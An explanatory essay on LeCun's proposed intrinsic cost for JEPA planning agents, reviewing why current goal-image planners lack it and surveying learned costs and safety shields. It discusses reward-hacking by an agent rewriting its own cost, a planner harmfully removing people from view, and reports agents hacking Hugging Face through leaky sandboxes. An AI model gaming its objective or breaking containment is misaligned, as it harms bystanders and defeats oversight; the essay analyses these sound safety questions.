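# Why no intrinsic-cost module has been built for objective-driven JEPA agents

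## The intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 proposal

The intrinsic cost is part of a design for autonomous AI agents that the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It is a fixed, untrained function that scores how bad a state of the world is for the agent. Its terms would include pain, hunger, fear of fire, pleasure in human company and the agent's safety rules. The agent would predict the outcomes of its possible actions and choose the actions whose outcomes score lowest.

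Since then, researchers, including LeCun's colleagues, have built other parts of the design and used them to control robots, but they have not built the intrinsic cost. Their planners are given an image of the goal and score each plan by how close its predicted result comes to that image. The three main explanations for the missing module are that the work hasn't been done yet, that nobody knows what to write in it, and that hardwiring it was a mistake. Which is right depends a good deal on what LeCun asked for.

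LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote the proposal, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that pursues the same programme. He presented it as a position paper, and it reports no experiments. He says that almost all of its ideas are other people's and that his contribution is mostly in how they fit together. He starts by asking why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly. His answer is that the teenager already has a model of how the physical world works and can foresee a skid without experiencing one.

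### States, predictions and energy

An encoder is a neural network that turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a vector of numbers called the latent state. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each number represents. A world model is a second network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and a possible action.

LeCun's preferred way to train such networks is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA encodes two pieces of data, say a stretch of video x and the stretch y that follows it, and a predictor learns to get from the encoding of x to the encoding of y. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, such as the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond. The encoder can drop this detail because a JEPA never has to reproduce y itself. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview,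 LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule in it. The method has a well-known failure called collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input. Prediction is then perfect but useless, so the training also has to force the encodings to carry information about their inputs.

LeCun uses the word "energy" for any single number that a system tries to keep low, and in the 2022 proposal it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Inside a JEPA, the energy is the prediction error, which is low when y is a plausible sequel to x. Inside the cost module, the energy measures what LeCun calls the agent's "discomfort", which is low when the state is a good one to be in. Suppose someone drops a lit match on dry straw. A fire is a very plausible sequel, so the first energy is low, but it is also a very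 bad one, so the second should be high. A network can learn the first kind of energy by watching video, but the second has to come from another source, which in LeCun's design is the intrinsic cost.

### The modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the paper, describes six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts later states. The cost module assigns a single number to any current or predicted state. The actor proposes sequences of actions and revises them. The short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator, which LeCun calls the most mysterious part of the proposal, sets up the other five modules for the task at hand, including the weights on the cost terms.

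LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. The system can then compute how a small change in an action would change the final cost, and improve a plan by adjusting its actions in the direction that lowers that cost.

The cost module consists of the intrinsic cost, which scores the current state, and the trainable critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost's output to pain and hunger in animals, and the critic's output to fear and elation, which are anticipatory. He expects machines built this way to have some equivalent of emotions.

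### One planning episode

LeCun describes two ways the agent can act. In Mode-1, a policy network maps the current state directly to an action, without making predictions or using the cost. In Mode-2, the agent plans, using the cost module to choose its actions.

A Mode-2 episode begins with perception. The encoder turns the sensor input into a latent state s[0], and the cost module scores that state and stores the result. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T], which at this stage may be little better than a guess. The world model plays the sequence forward, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction:

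s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores each predicted state, and the cost of the whole plan is the sum of the scores:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Next, the actor changes the actions to lower F, the world model predicts again, and the cost module scores the new prediction. These steps repeat until F is low enough. The agent then carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest of the plan. The memory stores the states and their costs so that the critic can learn from them later, and the agent observes the world again and starts over.

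Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. The agent plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first, observes the result and plans again. It replans because its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, and a new observation corrects them. Some uncertainty about the world remains however much the agent observes, so LeCun has the world model predict several possible futures for the same actions. The actor then minimises the average cost across them, or a combination of the average and the spread of the costs if the agent should avoid risk.

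LeCun notes that following gradients is efficient when the cost is a smooth function of the actions, but he allows other search methods when it is not. Recent JEPA planners often use the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated sampling. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), the planner starts with a bell curve over each action in a five-step sequence, centred on zero. It draws 300 candidate sequences from these curves and runs them through the world model. It keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, refits the curves to those 30, and draws again. After a number of rounds, the samples cluster around a low-cost plan. The method needs only a score for each candidate, not gradients, so it can handle a cost function with sudden jumps.

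Agents also differ in how much of a plan they carry out before planning again. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) executes one action and then replans, which is the textbook procedure. The point-cloud planner holds each of its five actions for five time steps, so one plan covers 25 steps. It has 50 steps to finish, enough for at most two plans. Both planners use LeCun's loop, but in place of his cost function they score each candidate plan by the distance between its last predicted state and an encoded goal.

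### The cost equations

In the 2022 proposal the function inside the loop is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

where s is a latent state, C(s) the total energy of that state, IC(s) the intrinsic cost and TC(s) the trainable critic. Each half is a weighted sum of smaller functions:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each of the k terms ICᵢ is one built-in drive, for example a function that rises as the battery empties, and uᵢ is its weight. The TCⱼ are the l parts of the critic, with weights vⱼ. Training changes the TCⱼ but not the ICᵢ. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ and can change them from one task to the next.

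The input s is either the current state from perception or a state that the world model predicts. A planner has to score states that have not happened yet, and no sensor can measure those, so each ICᵢ has to work on a latent state. A battery term, for instance, needs a way to recover the charge level from a vector whose individual numbers have no assigned meaning. A function that recovers a named quantity from a latent state is called a readout.

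The critic learns from the memory. Whenever the intrinsic cost scores a state, the memory stores three things together: the time τ, the state s_τ and the score IC(s_τ). For training, the critic retrieves an old state along with the score from some interval δ later, and adjusts itself to shrink the squared error

‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖²

Given enough such pairs, the critic can identify states that look harmless now but resemble ones that have tended to end badly, so the agent doesn't have to run its world model far into the future. LeCun mentions more elaborate versions that predict a discounted sum of future costs, and notes their similarity to actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning. In all of these versions the intrinsic cost provides the training signal, so without it this kind of critic has nothing to predict.

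The sum over time steps counts some discomfort twice if each predicted state contributes both its own intrinsic cost and a forecast of later intrinsic costs. Control engineers usually add the forecast only at the last state of the plan. LeCun does not discuss this issue, and it matters little here, but it illustrates how far the equations are from a specification that someone could implement directly.

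The critic can also specify the task. In LeCun's example, a robot has to put a nut on a screw. A trained network would measure how far the current state is from "nut on screw", and the configurator would activate that measure as a subgoal. Specific tasks therefore belong mainly in the critic, while the intrinsic cost covers what the agent should care about in any task.

This division also resolves an apparent contradiction. In the 2022 proposal, LeCun writes that his scheme differs from classical control because both the world model and the cost function are learned. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), by Anna Dawid and LeCun, says it differs from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known. The first statement is true of the critic, which is learned, and the second is true of the intrinsic cost, which someone writes by hand. In reinforcement learning,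 the reward normally comes from the environment, and an agent finds out what reward an action brings by trying it. An agent with an intrinsic cost has the function built in, so it can work out that a plan would have a high cost without carrying it out.

### What LeCun would put in it

LeCun gives two overlapping lists of candidate terms, a few pages apart. Most of the terms concern the state of the machine itself (bodily), dangers around it (situational), or people (social). A few others are drives meant mainly to help the agent learn.

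| Group | What raises the energy | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Overload from outside forces; harmful heat, current or chemicals; heavy power use; low charge | A full energy supply |
| Situational | Being close to fire or extreme heat; wielding dangerous tools | (none given) |
| Social | Pain in humans | Human company, praise, joy in people nearby |
| Learning drives | (none given) | Standing up and walking; new situations; actions with a visible effect |

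The categories overlap somewhat. Heat appears on both of LeCun's lists, once as a measurement of the robot's own condition and once as a fire to avoid. It makes sense to divide the entries by where the harm is, so that heat in the robot's casing is bodily and a stove across the room is situational. One entry, "fulfilling a particular program", fits no category and could cover almost anything.

LeCun writes that for the situational group, the energy should be high in an "easily-recognizable dangerous situation". A person can easily recognise a fire, but whoever builds the module has to write or train a function that does so, and LeCun does not describe one. This problem is harder for the social group, because joy and pain in other people are harder to define than fire.

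The terms for standing up and curiosity serve a different purpose, which is to help the agent learn. A legged robot whose intrinsic cost is lower when it stands will learn to walk, a skill it can then use for other purposes. Curiosity widens the range of situations from which the world model learns. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun describes it as acting where one's predictions are uncertain, seeing what happens and correcting the model. His example is an infant of about eight months who repeatedly drops toys from a high chair to watch them fall. Unlike a term for battery charge, a curiosity term depends on the agent's knowledge as much as on the state of the world.

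### Three plans scored by hand

Suppose a robot with a half-full battery has to take a box to the next room, and the door is stuck. Its intrinsic cost has two terms. The battery term is 1 minus the charge, so it runs from 0 when full to 1 when empty. The force term is 0 up to a contact force of 40 newtons and then rises steadily, reaching 1 at 80 newtons. The weight on the battery term is 1 and the weight on the force term is 2. (The numbers are invented; LeCun gives none.)

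The actor proposes three plans. In plan A, the robot shoves the door open. In plan B, it takes a ramp, which uses more power. In plan C, it squeezes through the gap, scraping the frame. All three deliver the box, so task success alone can't be used to choose between them. The world model predicts three states for each plan.

| Plan | Predicted charge | Predicted force (newtons) | Battery cost | Force cost, weighted | Total |
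|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shove | 0.48, 0.46, 0.44 | 20, 70, 20 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 3.12 |
| B: ramp | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 20, 20, 20 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| C: squeeze | 0.47, 0.43, 0.39 | 30, 50, 50 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 |

For plan A, the battery cost is 0.52 + 0.54 + 0.56 = 1.62. The force exceeds the limit once, by 30 newtons, which gives 30/40 = 0.75, or 1.50 after multiplying by the weight of 2. Plan B uses the most charge but has the lowest total cost because it never strains the arm. The robot takes its first step toward the ramp and plans again.

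The robot takes the detour because of two simple functions and a prediction, without being programmed to avoid stuck doors. LeCun finds this attractive. But the result depends heavily on the weights. If the weight on force were cut from 2 to 0.2, plan A would have the lower intrinsic cost, 1.77, although neither term has changed. The example also leaves out the critic. If the robot had previously run out of charge after reaching the far side of the ramp with a third of its charge left, the critic would add a penalty to the end of plan B, which might change the order again.

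### Why the function may not learn

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must not change, either through learning or through outside modification, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

LeCun does not explain how the drift would happen, but the rest of the design suggests an answer. Everything else in the agent works to lower the energy. If training could also change the function that computes the energy, changing that function would be the easiest way to lower it. An agent in a fire could reduce its discomfort by leaving, but learning to score fires as pleasant would take less effort. A JEPA fails in the same way when its encoder gives a constant output, because its score becomes perfect but no longer measures success. LeCun probably had this parallel in mind when he used the word "collapse". The function could also drift slowly, through small changes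 that each look harmless, until the agent has drives that nobody chose. Freezing the function prevents both failures, as long as the states it receives still mean what they meant when its designers wrote it.

The same reasoning covers safety rules. Meta AI's preview already counts the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a form of discomfort, alongside damage to the agent, and the 2022 proposal refers in passing to intrinsic cost terms that implement "safety guardrails". A guardrail is a cost term or constraint meant to rule out harmful actions whatever the task. Guardrails have since become prominent in LeCun's talks. His Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), use the title phrase for agents that choose their actions by minimising explicit objectives, subject to guardrails. In the slides, the task objective measures the distance from the goal, while the guardrail objectives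 are immutable and apply to every state along the predicted path. The whole path is scored because a robot could reach its goal by harmful means, such as driving through a crowd to get to a shelf. LeCun's Brown University lecture, *World Models* (2026), keeps this arrangement and still cites the 2022 proposal for it.

LeCun does not seem to have thought these terms would be hard to write. He argues that an objective is considerably simpler to engineer than a directly programmed behaviour, and more robust because the agent can adapt when conditions change. That is persuasive for the battery term above, which takes one line, but he gives no formula for it or for any other ICᵢ. Near the end of the 2022 proposal, he lists what is still missing and does not include the content of the intrinsic cost. The list covers whether a hierarchy of JEPAs can learn from video, how the actor should search,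 how the memory should work, and how the configurator could find its subgoals.

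## What the working prototypes minimise instead

The JEPA planners built since 2024, several with LeCun as a co-author, run the planning loop from his 2022 proposal but replace its cost with the distance between a predicted latent state and the encoding of a goal image. That distance is closest to the task measure in the critic, one half of his two-part cost, which could be how far a nut is from being on its screw. The planners have no counterpart to the other half, the intrinsic cost, which amounts to treating every state of the world as equally comfortable.

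### DINO-WM: six simulated tasks

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the simplest version. It uses an unchanged DINOv2 as its encoder, an image network that had learned general visual features from a large collection of pictures. The encoder divides a camera frame into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Only the predictor learns, from recordings of observations and actions that contain no rewards.

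To set a task, someone supplies an image of the desired outcome. The encoder turns it into a latent state z_g, and the planner searches with the cross-entropy method for the actions that minimise

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan. The formula subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The states before T matter only because the model needs them to work out ẑ_T.

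Zhou and colleagues tested the planner in six environments: a maze, two rooms joined by a door, a two-jointed arm, a T-shaped block to be pushed into position (Push-T), a rope, and a heap of about a hundred particles. They drew 50 random pairs of start and goal for each of the first four, and the planner succeeded in 98% of them in the maze, 96% in the rooms, 92% in the arm task and 90% in Push-T. For the rope and the particles, they measured the Chamfer distance, roughly the gap between the points of the final shape and the nearest points of the target. Over ten runs each, it was 0.41 for the rope and 0.26 for the particles, against 1.11 and 0.37 for the best competing method.

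DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the world models compared with DINO-WM, normally learn from rewards but had none here. TD-MPC2 failed every trial in the maze, the rooms, the arm task and Push-T. The results are therefore weak evidence of how DINO-WM would perform against a model trained with rewards.

Zhou and colleagues left rewards out because predicting them ties a model to the task those rewards define, and they wanted a model that could be used for any goal shown in a picture. This is a good argument against task rewards, but it doesn't apply to LeCun's intrinsic cost, which is the same in every task and is separate from the world model.

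The distance was also hard to minimise by gradient descent, LeCun's preferred method. On Push-T without replanning, gradient descent succeeded 28% of the time and the cross-entropy method 86%. In the two rooms, replanning raised the cross-entropy method's success rate from 74% to 96%.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: a real robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on about 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot, which people steered by remote control. The recordings include failures as well as successes, with no labels to tell them apart.

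The planner minimises

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

Here z_k is the encoding of the current frame, s_k is the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and P is the latent state the model predicts after T actions. The subscript 1 denotes an L1 distance, which sums absolute rather than squared differences.

Assran and colleagues tested the planner with a single uncalibrated camera in two labs that do not appear in the training video. They ran ten trials per task in each lab and compared the planner with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

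| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

With ten trials, one success changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Picking and placing the box succeeded more often than grasping it, although placing it requires a grasp. The planner received extra images for pick-and-place, which may have helped.

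The three pictures showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In LeCun's design, the configurator chooses subgoals and switches between them. Here the researchers chose the subgoals themselves and set a fixed timetable for switching.

The system limits each action to moving the gripper about 13 centimetres. Assran and colleagues justify this limit by the rarity of larger movements in the training data, rather than by safety. The limit is also separate from the cost, because it prevents the planner from sampling longer movements at all, so they are never scored. It reliably excludes those movements but doesn't take outcomes into account, so it would still allow a shorter movement that hits someone in the face.

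In a comparison with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, the planner looked only one action ahead. It took 16 seconds to choose each action, after ten rounds of 800 candidates. Because the last predicted state is then also the next state, the planner scores every state it is about to enter, but only by its resemblance to the goal image.

### What the other planners varied

PLDM (Vlad Sobal and colleagues, 2025) trains its encoder together with its predictor instead of using a pretrained one. It also plans by minimising the distance to an encoded goal. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) group it with DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as JEPA-WMs. They report that PLDM generalised better than goal-conditioned reinforcement learning on two-dimensional navigation tasks, especially when the training trajectories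 were poor.

A large study of what makes JEPA-WM planners succeed excluded any component that predicts rewards or values from its definition of a JEPA-WM. It compared several image and video encoders, predictors of different designs and depths, training schemes, and four search methods. The only costs it compared were the L1 and L2 distances, both of which measure only closeness to the goal. L2, which is based on squared differences, did better throughout.

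The planning objective in Terver and colleagues' study does have a part that concerns the robot's body:

L = L_vis + α L_prop

L_vis is the distance between the predicted and goal images in latent space, and L_prop is the same kind of distance for the robot's readings of its own position. The weight α is 0.1 in the simulated tasks where the model receives such readings. L_prop measures only whether the robot ends in the right pose, not strain or heat along the way, so it is not one of LeCun's bodily terms, despite the resemblance. It helps when the robot is close to its goal. Without the position readings, a simulated arm came near its goal and then oscillated, because the last small movements barely changed the encoding of the image.

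The study also gives lower figures for DINO-WM than the original paper: 82% in the maze, 64% in the two rooms and 66% on Push-T. It averages results over several late stages of training, which may explain part of the gap. The study's best model reached 84%, 79% and 70% on the same tasks. High success rates for goal-image planning are therefore rather sensitive to how they are measured, even in simple simulations.

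All of these planners score the end of the plan. Some of the same researchers built one that scores every step. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, use

E = ‖z_g − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_g − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖z_g − ẑ_H‖

where H is the number of steps in the plan. They tested it in two rooms with a randomly placed wall. Scoring the whole path raised success from 89% to 97%, which they attribute to more efficient routes and less sensitivity to prediction errors. Like LeCun's cost, this one covers every predicted state, but what it measures at each state is still the distance to the goal.

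### Costs learned from experience

Two images can look alike even when it takes a long time to get from the state in one to the state in the other. If the goal is just behind a wall, the encoder represents a ball on the near side almost as if it were at the goal, although the ball has to move away from the goal and through a door to get there. Several papers from 2026 address this problem by learning a better measure of progress.

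Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that distance in latent space reflects travel time. They start from a very simple cost, which is 1 at every time step when the agent is not at the goal and 0 when it is. The total cost of a trip is then the number of steps it takes. For a state s_t, the next state s_{t+1} and a goal g, training pushes the estimated value V towards

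V(s_t, g) = −1 + γ V(s_{t+1}, g)

where V is minus the latent distance to the goal and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. Since random trajectories rarely take the shortest route, the training gives more weight to cases that turned out better than the estimate. The most successful variant also lets the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A.

This is the closest these prototypes come to LeCun's trainable critic. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) notes that his critic trains on past states and the intrinsic cost that followed them, so it has no target in a system without an intrinsic cost. Destrade and colleagues use a different target, which is whether the agent has reached its goal yet. A critic trained on this can predict how long the agent will take to get there, but not whether damage will occur.

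*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) gets a similar measure by counting steps in recordings. If one image comes 12 steps after another in the same recording, the cost of getting from the earlier to the later should be about 12. For images from different recordings, training pushes the cost above a minimum so that unrelated states do not seem close. The paper adds this training to LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns directly from pixels.

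*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* keeps the encoder and world model fixed and trains a small network, the adapter, that adjusts latent states before the planner compares them. Training begins with starting points close to the goal, where the distance between unadjusted latent states works well. When a run succeeds, later images should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones. The adapter learns this order, the planner uses the improved cost from starting points further away, and the process repeats.

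| Work | Task | Plain latent distance | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destrade and colleagues | Wall with a door, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| | Wall with a door, larger steps | 89% | 96% |
| | Maze | 54% | 63% |
| Bai and Xiong | Two rooms | 99% | 100% |
| | Reaching with an arm | 95% | 97% |
| | Push-T | 86% | 69% |
| *Learning Latent Goal Costs* | Wall with a door | 54% | 98% |
| | U-shaped maze | 82% | 96% |

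The rows come from different models and tests, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Most of the adapter's gain comes from cases where a wall blocked the straight line to the goal. Success in those cases rose from 4 of 23 to 22 of 23.

On Push-T, by contrast, plain distance worked better. Bai and Xiong found that the step-counting cost brought the agent to the block but did badly at turning it into place, with about 14 failures after contact in 50 episodes, against 6 for plain distance. They therefore use plain distance for tasks that involve pushing and lifting objects. The extra training still helped on a cube-handling task, where it raised success from 68% to 82% with plain distance as the planning cost in both cases.

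These methods improve how the planner measures progress, but someone still has to specify the goal. In each of them, the cost is a function of a state and a goal, so it cannot be computed without a goal image. LeCun's intrinsic cost, IC(s), depends only on the state, so it could signal a low battery even when the robot has no task.

The adapter paper also avoids relying on designers' knowledge. It could have trained the adapter on the true length of the shortest route, which was known for both environments, but did not because this would build knowledge of those environments into the method. That is sensible for a general way of learning goals, but the intrinsic cost exists so that designers can build in what they know. As future work for their library, Terver and colleagues also suggest learning better costs for specific tasks, from demonstrations or sparse rewards.

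### Two plans with the same final image

Suppose a robot has to move 4 metres down a corridor in four steps, and a person is about to walk across its path. In plan A, the robot keeps moving and hits the person on the second step. In plan B, it waits for one step and then speeds up. The person has left the camera's view by the end of either plan, so both end with the same image. For simplicity, let the latent distance equal the distance in metres.

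| | Plan A: keep moving | Plan B: wait |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted position (metres) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2.5, 4 |
| Distance to goal (metres) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 1.5, 0 |
| Cost of the last state only | 0 | 0 |
| Cost summed over the path | 6 | 7.5 |
| Steps with a collision | 1 | 0 |

A planner that scores only the last state, as in DINO-WM, rates the two plans equally, so chance in the sampling determines which one it carries out. Summing the distance over the path makes things worse, because plan A then scores better. Waiting in plan B keeps the robot away from its goal for longer, and the sum includes no penalty for plan A's collision. Summing a learned measure of travel time over the path would also favour plan A, which is ahead at the second and third steps and never behind.

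Adding a collision term with weight w to the summed cost raises plan A's cost to 6 + w and leaves plan B's at 7.5, so the robot waits if w is greater than 1.5. The term is easy to write here because the table shows which step has a collision. A real planner would have to detect the collision in a predicted latent state.

The distance to a goal image responds to any difference between the pictures, whatever it means, so it can increase when harm leaves a visible trace, but harmless differences can increase it too. If the goal image showed an empty corridor, the distance would go up if the last frame showed a person lying hurt on the floor, but also if the person were standing there unhurt. A planner that could make people leave the frame would therefore lower its cost by doing so. None of the experiments above tests this, since their tasks involve mazes, blocks, cups and boxes, with no people.

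### Goal-image distance and the intrinsic cost compared

As the example shows, the two costs differ in what the planner scores along the way. They also differ in where they come from and how long they last.

| | Goal-image distance | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Whoever supplies the picture, with the encoder determining which differences count | The designers |
| When it changes | With every new goal, and sometimes within a task | Never, though the configurator can change the weights |
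| What it covers | Usually the last predicted state | Every predicted state |
| Whether it can express "never" | No | Approximately, with a large enough penalty |

A person who sets a task with a goal image has to include everything that matters in the picture. That is reasonable for a cup on a table. It works badly for conditions that apply to every task, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting anyone, because someone would have to show them again each time and many aren't visible in a photograph. A designer can write such a condition once, if it can be written at all.

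Learning the goal cost changes the first two rows of the table somewhat, because training data help determine which differences count and the measure changes whenever it trains on new data. LeCun allows no learning in the intrinsic cost, which rules out this kind of change.

The last row is less favourable to LeCun than it looks, because his 2022 formula is a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. In the corridor, a penalty of 2 is enough to make the robot wait one step. If the person were slow and waiting added 3 to the total, the same robot would drive into them. The configurator could also lower the penalty's weight for a particular task. To enforce a rule without exception, the planner has to discard every plan that breaks it, however well the plan scores otherwise. LeCun's later phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests this kind of constraint,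 which is a different mechanism from an extra term in the sum.

### Planners that come closer

The evidence that nobody has built the module is limited. It consists of the planners described above and a brief search of preprints, which did not cover code repositories, news or company documents. An intrinsic cost could well exist outside the work reviewed, which itself includes one partial exception.

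In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a system that parks simulated vehicles. They froze a trained LeWorldModel and added hand-written rules against collisions, leaving the permitted area, and jackknifing, in which a trailer folds against the vehicle pulling it. Each rule is a function that must stay at or above zero at every predicted step. The planner treats the rules as hard limits rather than as penalties to trade off. It keeps only as much of a plan as it can follow with a backup manoeuvre, here stopping, without breaking a rule.

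The rules concern positions and angles, which the latent state does not directly provide. Kim and colleagues therefore use labelled data to train two readouts. One turns predicted latent states into the vehicle's motion, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current image. To allow for errors, they measure how far the motion predictions miss on drives that the readout did not train on. They then widen each predicted path into a tube that should contain the real path with a chosen probability, and check the rules against the whole tube.

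When parking a tractor with a trailer, the planner without the shield succeeded in 60.4% of trials and broke a rule in 34.4%. With the shield, it succeeded in 82.3% and never broke a rule. The full system broke no rules in its 288 trials, which also covered parking a car and parking in a photorealistic scene.

This is a safety term in a JEPA planner, and it expresses "never", so a small part of what LeCun described has been built. The system has no drives and no critic, and its rules are about parking. Its guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still while the plan runs, so it wouldn't cover the person crossing the corridor. Kim and colleagues also cite three other recent projects that add learned predictors of failure, risk or constraints to planning, and one of these may come closer to LeCun's description.

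Other researchers have built safety filters for world models that are not JEPAs. The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a generative world model to keep a real Franka arm from spilling Skittles out of an open bag. It identifies latent states from which the arm can no longer prevent a spill, and steers the arm away from them. The filter works on camera images and goes beyond avoiding collisions, but it handles only one fixed kind of failure.

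*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose which failure to avoid by supplying an image of it. This is in effect a goal image with the sign reversed. Images can therefore express prohibitions if the planner has a separate input for them, but the user still has to think of each state to avoid. The method needs only an encoder and a model that predicts latent states from actions, so it might carry over to a JEPA.

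These planners are further from having built-in drives than from having safety rules. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) simulates agents with a fixed pain signal and a memory of which activities caused it. In the main experiment, 2,000 simulated floor layers wear out their knees at different rates. Those that feel pain, remember it and switch to gentler work keep working until age 59.6 on average, compared with 55.2 for the same bodies without pain or memory. The signal does roughly what LeCun wanted from a bodily term, but an agent feels pain only while doing the harmful work, so it has to try an activity to find out that it hurts. LeCun's agent would need to apply the same term to states that its world model has only predicted.

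## The view that the module is only delayed

Nobody has set out this view as a complete argument, but LeCun's statements supply most of it. On this view, researchers have been working on the world model, which is harder, and have little professional incentive to build the intrinsic cost. Once agents can predict the results of their actions well enough, engineers will write the cost terms, test them and freeze them. The argument has five premises.

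| Premise | Who states it |
|---|---|
| The world model is the main obstacle, so it comes first | LeCun states the first half (2022); the second half is a reconstruction |
| An objective is easier to write than a behaviour | LeCun (2022) |
| Many guardrails are simple, low-level rules | LeCun (2025) |
| Evolution hardwired comparable drives into animals | LeCun (2025) |
| Benchmarks score goal-reaching, so nobody gains by building the module | Reconstruction |

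In the 2022 proposal, LeCun writes that designing and training world models are arguably "the main obstacles towards real progress in AI over the next decades". The preview by Meta AI makes the same point and gives examples of what else remained undefined: how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory. The examples don't include the content of the intrinsic cost. LeCun doesn't conclude that the cost can wait, but he would probably have mentioned it if he had expected trouble with it.

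### Guardrails in LeCun's talks, 2023 to 2026

Guardrails come up only in passing in the 2022 proposal, in a remark that reweighting the intrinsic cost in complicated ways could make the agent's basic drives hard to control. Guardrails soon became a selling point, and in slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) presented the same modules, including the intrinsic cost, under the name "objective-driven AI".

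In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun claims that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction". The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. LeCun proposes to address it by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes, which are environments closed off from the outside world. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for human and superhuman entities through law making.

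The same slides list three things LeCun's group was working on: learning from video, dialogue systems that plan their answers, and hierarchical planning. None of them is a guardrail, as one would expect if the module is only delayed. A separate list of unsolved problems fits that view less well, because it includes finding intrinsic objectives for curiosity, a drive that LeCun's 2022 scheme places in the intrinsic cost. The list also includes learning cost modules from observed behaviour, but in the 2022 scheme a cost learned that way belongs to the critic.

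In Paris in February 2025, LeCun asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He contrasted this with fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to adjust the behaviour of large language models.

LeCun made his most specific statement that August, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had told a conference that AI needs a "maternal instinct" towards people, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", in a post that midian182 quotes in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He proposed hardwiring the architecture of AI systems so that they can act only towards the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails.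 He named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails, and said that many simple ones would also be needed. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: a robot must never run anyone over, and it must not swing its arm close to people, especially when holding a kitchen knife.

By October 2026, interviewers were asking LeCun about real incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what their users asked, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

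This remark is about language-model agents and their containment, so it isn't direct evidence about cost functions. It does show that LeCun regards safety as a matter of competent engineering. But if the agents did what people asked and still broke into another company, the request left out something that a guardrail should have supplied. The incident also makes his 2024 answer to the alignment problem, trial and error in a sandbox, look harder to carry out, because it requires a sandbox that works.

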